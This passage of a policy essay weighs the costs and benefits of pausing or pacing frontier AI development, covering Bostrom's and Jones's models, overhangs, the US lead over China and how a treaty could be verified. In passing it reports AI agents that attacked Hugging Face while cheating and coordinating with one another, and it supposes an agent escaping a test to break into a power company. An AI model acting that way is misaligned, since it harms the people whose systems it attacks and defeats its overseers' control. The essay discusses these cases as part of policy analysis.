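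He assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. He also assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine will keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, slightly more than 40. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, the threshold falls to 33%.

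These thresholds apply to a choice between now and never, which is not the choice that supporters of a delay propose. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays as best for life expectancy:

| Annual reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
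|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the initial risk from launch is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die in that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss is also about two points. The gain and the loss nearly balance, and the best delay is only eight months. The best delay is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting is pointless if research is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast.

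The 2.5% death rate is too high, however. Bostrom gets it by assuming that someone with 40 years left has a 1 in 40 chance of dying every year. Only about 0.76% of people die each year, because most are far from old age. With that figure, his formula gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. If research halves the risk every year, the best delay rises less, from 2.6 years to 4.4. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, which shortens these delays somewhat, but Bostrom's simplification still makes haste look considerably better than it is.

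His other refinements lengthen the optimal delay in some cases and shorten it in others. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people also value extra years less the more they already have, the best choice is to wait about 13 months.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects it to improve fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, because researchers can then study the real system. In most of his scenarios, it is best to pause at that point for between a few months and a few years. In one of them, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety improves slowly until AGI exists. A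 planner who could speed up development would build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than otherwise.

He finds that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch. Some people who want cures soon would disagree with those who can wait, and an average over everybody does not show this conflict. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

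In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so on Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for becoming richer. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Another year of AI then adds 10% of a year's consumption, while the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, so it is worth continuing.

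As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their annual consumption. In this example, they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice as much to spend, people should use the AI for 40 years. They become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss from another year is equivalent to 12% of consumption and the gain is only 10%, so they should not start.

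In a second version, the risk comes all at once when people adopt the AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking:

| Value of an extra dollar to someone twice as rich | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About half | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

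In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. Longer lives are worth a much larger risk, because a lower risk of dying from disease directly offsets a higher risk of dying in a catastrophe. The strongest case for speed is therefore medical, though the benefits might be slow to arrive.

Jones says that his annual risks are "completely made up", and his largest acceptable risks come from comparing AI now with no AI at all. In that comparison, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90% if AI halves the death rate, because a society that refuses AI never gets the longer lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, people can still enjoy the benefits after a delay, so caring about the future favours caution. Jones notes that safety research might make a delay worthwhile. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth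 vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends his model to include pauses. Houlden corrected an error in the code in 2025, and the corrected results include some cases in which a pause is best.

### Could a pause backfire?

All these calculations assume that a delay reduces the risk, or at least does not increase it. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm, apart from passing the lead to China or another outsider. The best known is an "overhang", in which chips and methods keep improving during the pause and, when it ends, companies use all the improvements at once, so AI advances in one dangerous jump.

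The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasts. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it increases by about 15% during a six-month pause and 16-fold during a ten-year one. Developers might also stockpile chips and ideas, though they would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for training.

An overhang, the computing power that builds up while training is paused, is a serious objection to a long pause that ends suddenly but a much weaker objection to pacing. Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every six months, and companies normally build a new model after each doubling. After a year-long pause, the next model could use four times as much computing power as the last one instead of twice as much. A rule that no model may use more than twice as much as its predecessor would restore the smaller step. Less computing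 power would also build up during regular waits between generations than during a complete stop.

A pause also gives people less practice with more capable models. Schools, companies and governments learn partly by using AI, and after a long pause they might have to adapt to several years of progress at once. But people also need time to learn from each model before the next one replaces it. Axios reported that Altman has suggested slowing down so that society can "harden around some of these new capability levels".

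The third worry is that safety research would suffer. In 2023, opponents of a pause argued that it would confine researchers to models no more capable than GPT-4. They pointed out that safety researchers had achieved little before they had powerful models to study. Pausing too early might also seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later pause that was necessary.

### What to do with the extra time

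Amodei largely agrees with the critics about 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong. For example, researchers could study real cheating and coordination between AI systems in the agents that attacked Hugging Face. As with option value, a delay is valuable only if people learn from it, and they can now learn a good deal.

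He also thinks time is short. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents with greater capabilities could take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a personal forecast, but it explains why he would not follow Bostrom's suggestion to wait for AGI and pause then. Both agree that researchers learn most from the real system, but they disagree about whether today's models are already close enough to it to justify slowing down.

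In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that a wiser civilisation would restrain AI considerably, even though people alive today would lose out. He argues that the time available for safety research matters even if AI systems do most of it. He takes overhangs and political backlash seriously, and he warns that shutting down nearly all AI development could also stop the safety research that the extra time was meant to allow. A well-designed pause would have to let researchers keep running and modifying powerful models under supervision.

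The employees' letter lists broader uses for the time: to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Security is the most concrete of these. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Delaying the release of such a model by a few months gives the makers of that software that time to repair it.

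In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, doubts that the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would be enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. If he is right, the delay would also lead to more deaths. By the earlier count, about 1.9% of the people now alive would die because of a ten-year delay. To offset those deaths, the delay would have to remove nearly two-thirds of a 3% risk, or about a fifth of a 10% risk.

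Some people who want rapid AI progress favour a slower pace because they think it would avoid longer delays later. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up this view as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Nuclear power shows how an accident can cause a longer delay than caution would have. A year after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990.

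### Existing models can stay in use

A limit on frontier development need not delay existing uses of AI. Hospitals could keep introducing current models, and drug companies could keep testing AI-designed molecules. Many scientific tools would also fall outside the limit. DeepMind, for example, trained AlphaFold with a tiny fraction of the computing power that a frontier model needs.

A pause could free some chips for medical research, though companies would not necessarily use them that way. A limit would postpone only the benefits that need a more capable model than any now available. These may be the largest benefits, but a rule can make exceptions for them. For instance, a regulator could let cancer researchers use a new model in a secure facility while its developer was still testing whether it was safe to release to the public.

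Governments can also make cures available sooner by speeding up trials. In 2020, less than 100 days after enrolling their first patient, British researchers showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among people with severe Covid.

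## Does restraint help if China or other developers stay outside?

The estimates of what would be lost through delay assumed that every important developer would wait. If only some wait, the others may take the lead, and those that refuse to slow down are likely to be the least cautious. The danger could then be greater than if nobody had held back.

Suppose a group of careful companies is sure to build the first very powerful AI if it hurries, and that hurrying carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Taking more time would cut the risk to 5% if the group still finished first, but an outsider might finish first instead, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the outsider has a one in five chance of winning, the overall risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20%, or 8%, so the group should slow down. If the outsider's chance is one in two, the risk rises to 12.5% and the group should hurry. The two choices are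 equally risky when the outsider's chance is one in three.

This objection only works if the outsider is more dangerous than the careful companies when they hurry. If the outsider's risk were also 10%, slowing down could not make things worse. But a rival's victory might be dangerous even if its AI worked perfectly. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and a government using AI to make its rule permanent would be an existential catastrophe by most definitions. People who fear this will put the outsider's risk well above 20%. At 50%, the break-even chance falls to one in nine.

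### How far a lead stretches

Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to slow down together without giving up "the United States' lead in AI", so any delay must be shorter than that lead. For example, suppose American developers would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and Chinese developers would reach it nine months later. If the Americans took six extra months to work on safety, they would still arrive three months ahead, but a nine-month delay would eliminate their lead.

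Slowing down gradually makes the lead last longer. The table shows how soon the outsiders would catch up if they kept going at a steady speed:

| The leaders' pace compared with the outsiders' | 3-month lead | 7-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths | 15 months | 35 months | 45 months |
| Half | 6 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| Complete pause | 3 months | 7 months | 9 months |

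The total delay is the same in each column. Leaders who work at half speed for 18 months end up nine months behind where they would have been, as they would after a nine-month pause. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. With a nine-month lead, the democracies on their own could not gain that much time without being overtaken, which helps to explain why he also wants talks with China and strict controls on chip exports.

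A lead can also shrink faster than the table suggests. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months. If the outsiders' research became seven times as fast during a complete pause, a seven-month lead would last one month. Amodei's proposed speed limit has a similar problem. Once AI can build a new model in 10 days, an outsider without that rule could complete ten generations while a company bound by a 90-day wait completed one.

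### How far behind is China?

American developers are ahead, but estimates of their lead differ. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that Chinese models trailed by 6% in performance in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Yet in late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated in January that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023.

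A small difference in scores can represent many months of work. If an American model gets 96% of a test right and a Chinese model gets 93%, the Chinese model makes nearly twice as many mistakes. The gap can be much larger on harder tests. Estimates of the American lead in months are more useful here, because they can be compared with the time a pause would take from that lead.

Six to nine months seems a reasonable guess for the American lead over China, but the comparisons behind that estimate mostly cover released models. American developers have stronger unreleased models, so their true lead may be longer. It may also be easy to lose. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*.

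Export controls help to maintain the American lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains that the controls, weaker domestic chips and a shortage of capital leave Chinese companies with much less computing power, so they concentrate on getting more out of each chip. They also use distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told the US Senate that this keeps them "right on our heels". Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from restrictions on them, but the claim is plausible because distillation is a well-known technique and an obvious way to make up for a lack of chips.

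A rival could close the gap with a leading developer in a day by stealing its model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. If that is even partly true, Chinese developers may also obtain the models that American developers race to build.

Developers outside an agreement can legally build on open-weight models instead of starting from scratch. The Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot, for example, publish the parameters of many of their models. A pause at the frontier cannot withdraw models that are already published, but it would delay the next dangerous capability. If open models trail the frontier by seven months, defenders have about seven months after a capability first appears to prepare for everyone having it. Going beyond the published models still takes a great many chips, so export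 controls matter even when the parameters are free.

### Would followers slow down too?

Developers that learn from the leaders' models may slow down when the leaders do. *America First* suggests that coordination among American companies alone might therefore slow the whole frontier while preserving their lead, but describes this as speculation.

For example, suppose 60% of the followers' progress depends on copying the leaders and the leaders halve their pace. The followers' pace falls to 70% of what it was. They still gain on the leaders, but a seven-month lead lasts 35 months instead of the 14 it would last if the followers didn't slow down. If all their progress came from copying, they would never catch up.

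Nobody knows the real percentage. *America First* sensibly proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on what publicly available American models can already do. It also describes a scenario in which American companies slow their releases while their internal progress continues at nearly the same speed. That would protect the lead but do much less for safety, because unreleased models can also cause harm. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

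Followers might not slow down much. They can go on studying models that are already public. They also have ideas of their own. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which models carry out programming tasks by themselves. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China, so if one follower runs out of ideas, another may simply take its place. A pause might even encourage followers, because a company that had given up hope of winning might think it could now catch up.

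### What China and the United States have said and done

Chinese officials and publications have recently taken extreme risks more seriously. On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI systems might pursue aims people never intended, putting humanity's survival at risk. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk. But the essay did not call for a slowdown. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. He also has the impression that Chinese companies expect AI to match people but do not yet take superintelligence seriously.

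Chinese leaders may also mean something different by "AI risk". *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, listed six major risks in September, starting with threats to China's political system and ideology. Western campaigners worry about censorship as well as extinction, so they may dislike these priorities. Still, the Chinese Communist Party dislikes anything it cannot control, which gives it a good reason to avoid uncontrollable AI.

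China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. The plan could slip, as earlier plans for a general AI law have. China has already required companies since August 2023 to assess many public chatbots and register them with the authorities. Those rules mostly concern the chatbots' output, and they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they do not cover the stage at which a frontier developer might lose control.

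The two governments have taken three small steps together this year:

| Meeting in 2026 | What they agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | To hold talks on AI | What the talks should achieve |
| September, Washington | To set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Which incidents to report, how quickly and to whom |
| November, Shenzhen | To establish "minimum guardrails" | What the guardrails are |

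In May, China and the United States agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials a few days before President Xi Jinping's state visit. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) then listed the AI channel. In November, the two countries' leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which also reports that the United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting.

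The incident channel is the most concrete of these commitments and could be useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese power company, American officials could explain what had happened before Beijing mistook the break-in for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. But the hotline did not limit either side's weapons, and such a channel works only if both governments are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

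Neither the American nor the Chinese government has committed to slowing AI development. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for the two countries to address its risks. Trump has also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). China gives up little by calling for safety, and the country behind in a race has an obvious interest in asking the leader to be careful. But it makes little sense to blame China alone for the lack of a joint slowdown when the American government does not want one.

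### What one state could check about another

States could verify limits on large data centres fairly well. A site with 100,000 advanced chips uses about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can photograph its power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors could also count new chips, because very few factories can make the best ones, though they would need access to Chinese factories to count the chips made there.

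Even a good count leaves room for cheating. Suppose a country has four million chips and inspectors know the total to within 5%, leaving up to 200,000 unaccounted for. At the speed in the earlier example, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about two weeks. They would be hard to hide at a single site, but twenty sites with 10,000 chips each would look much like ordinary data centres. The distances between sites would, however, make training slower and more difficult.

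Satellites cannot show what a chip is calculating. They also would not detect a better training method, a stolen model or a company using its newest model to build the next one. Evaluators embedded in a company might notice some of this, but few governments would let a rival's inspectors work in their most advanced AI labs, since the inspectors could learn how to copy the models.

Arms control has run into both kinds of problem. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. They did not limit the warheads on each missile, and both countries added more. The same year, governments signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A ban on certain AI research could be broken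 secretly in the same way. A limit on AI data centres would be more like the missile agreement, because compliance would be easier to check but developers could still improve their algorithms.

### Could a deal with China hold?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted American officials to use the September dialogue to discuss loss of control and begin working out how both countries could moderate the speed of AI development. It did not expect an immediate treaty. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Beall (2025) said the countries are in two races, one for commercial, military and political advantage and another towards superintelligence. This distinction could help negotiators, because the countries could keep competing to sell chatbots and robots while limiting the few enormous training runs most likely to produce something neither could control.

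Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that such a treaty would be extremely unstable. Any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also realise that falling a few months behind could leave it behind permanently. Each side would be tempted to break the agreement, which no court could enforce, and would expect the other to do the same.

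Countries can reach an agreement even if they mistrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles while locked in the kind of "adversarial competition" that the Heritage Foundation (2026) describes between the United States and China. Each government could enforce those limits by threatening to resume building. Such a threat works as long as a country can detect cheating and respond before the cheater gains a decisive advantage.

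Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest once AI can do most AI research. If inspectors take two months to discover a secret project, the cheater gains two months, which its rival can probably make up. If AI has made research ten times as fast, the cheater makes as much progress in those two months as it once would have made in 20. An agreement would be easier to enforce if the countries made it before that acceleration and if it limited the acceleration.

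States may try to stop each other even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks warned that an American attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence could provoke Chinese retaliation, possibly a cyberattack, as reported in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*. Weeks earlier, Wang had told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The threat of sabotage might discourage a government from racing, but it is a poor substitute for inspections because it might also start a war.

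### When most of the computing power is enough

Most of the computing power used for frontier AI belongs to American companies, so a limit that covered only them would still cover most of the field. How much it reduced the risk would depend partly on how the rest was divided. Suppose members of an agreement have 80% of the world's AI chips, and a single outsider with the other 20% could build a dangerous model in three months. If 20 outsiders had 1% each instead, any one of them would need five years. Better methods that cut the computing required to a quarter would shorten those five years to 15 months, and an outsider who stole a dangerous model wouldn't need to build one.

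Whether restraint helps also depends on the type of danger. If the main risk is losing control of the most capable system, restraint by the leaders helps directly for as long as they keep their lead. If the risk is that a terrorist will use any sufficiently good model to design a virus, restraint by the leaders only postpones the danger until an outsider publishes such a model. The delay may still save many lives if governments use it to improve the screening of DNA orders, but it would achieve almost nothing if nobody used the time.

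Members could also agree to speed up again if their lead over outsiders fell below, say, three months. This would make joining easier, because members would not be committing to fall behind. But estimates of the lead are so rough that members might speed up unnecessarily, or notice too late that an outsider had passed them. Such a clause would also give each member an incentive to exaggerate how close the outsiders were.

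Members can also improve outsiders' safety. Companies that copy American models can copy American safety methods too, if somebody publishes the methods and using them does not make the models much more expensive. In the example at the beginning, the outsider had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If better methods reduced that to 10%, the careful companies could slow down without increasing the overall risk, even if the outsider was certain to win.
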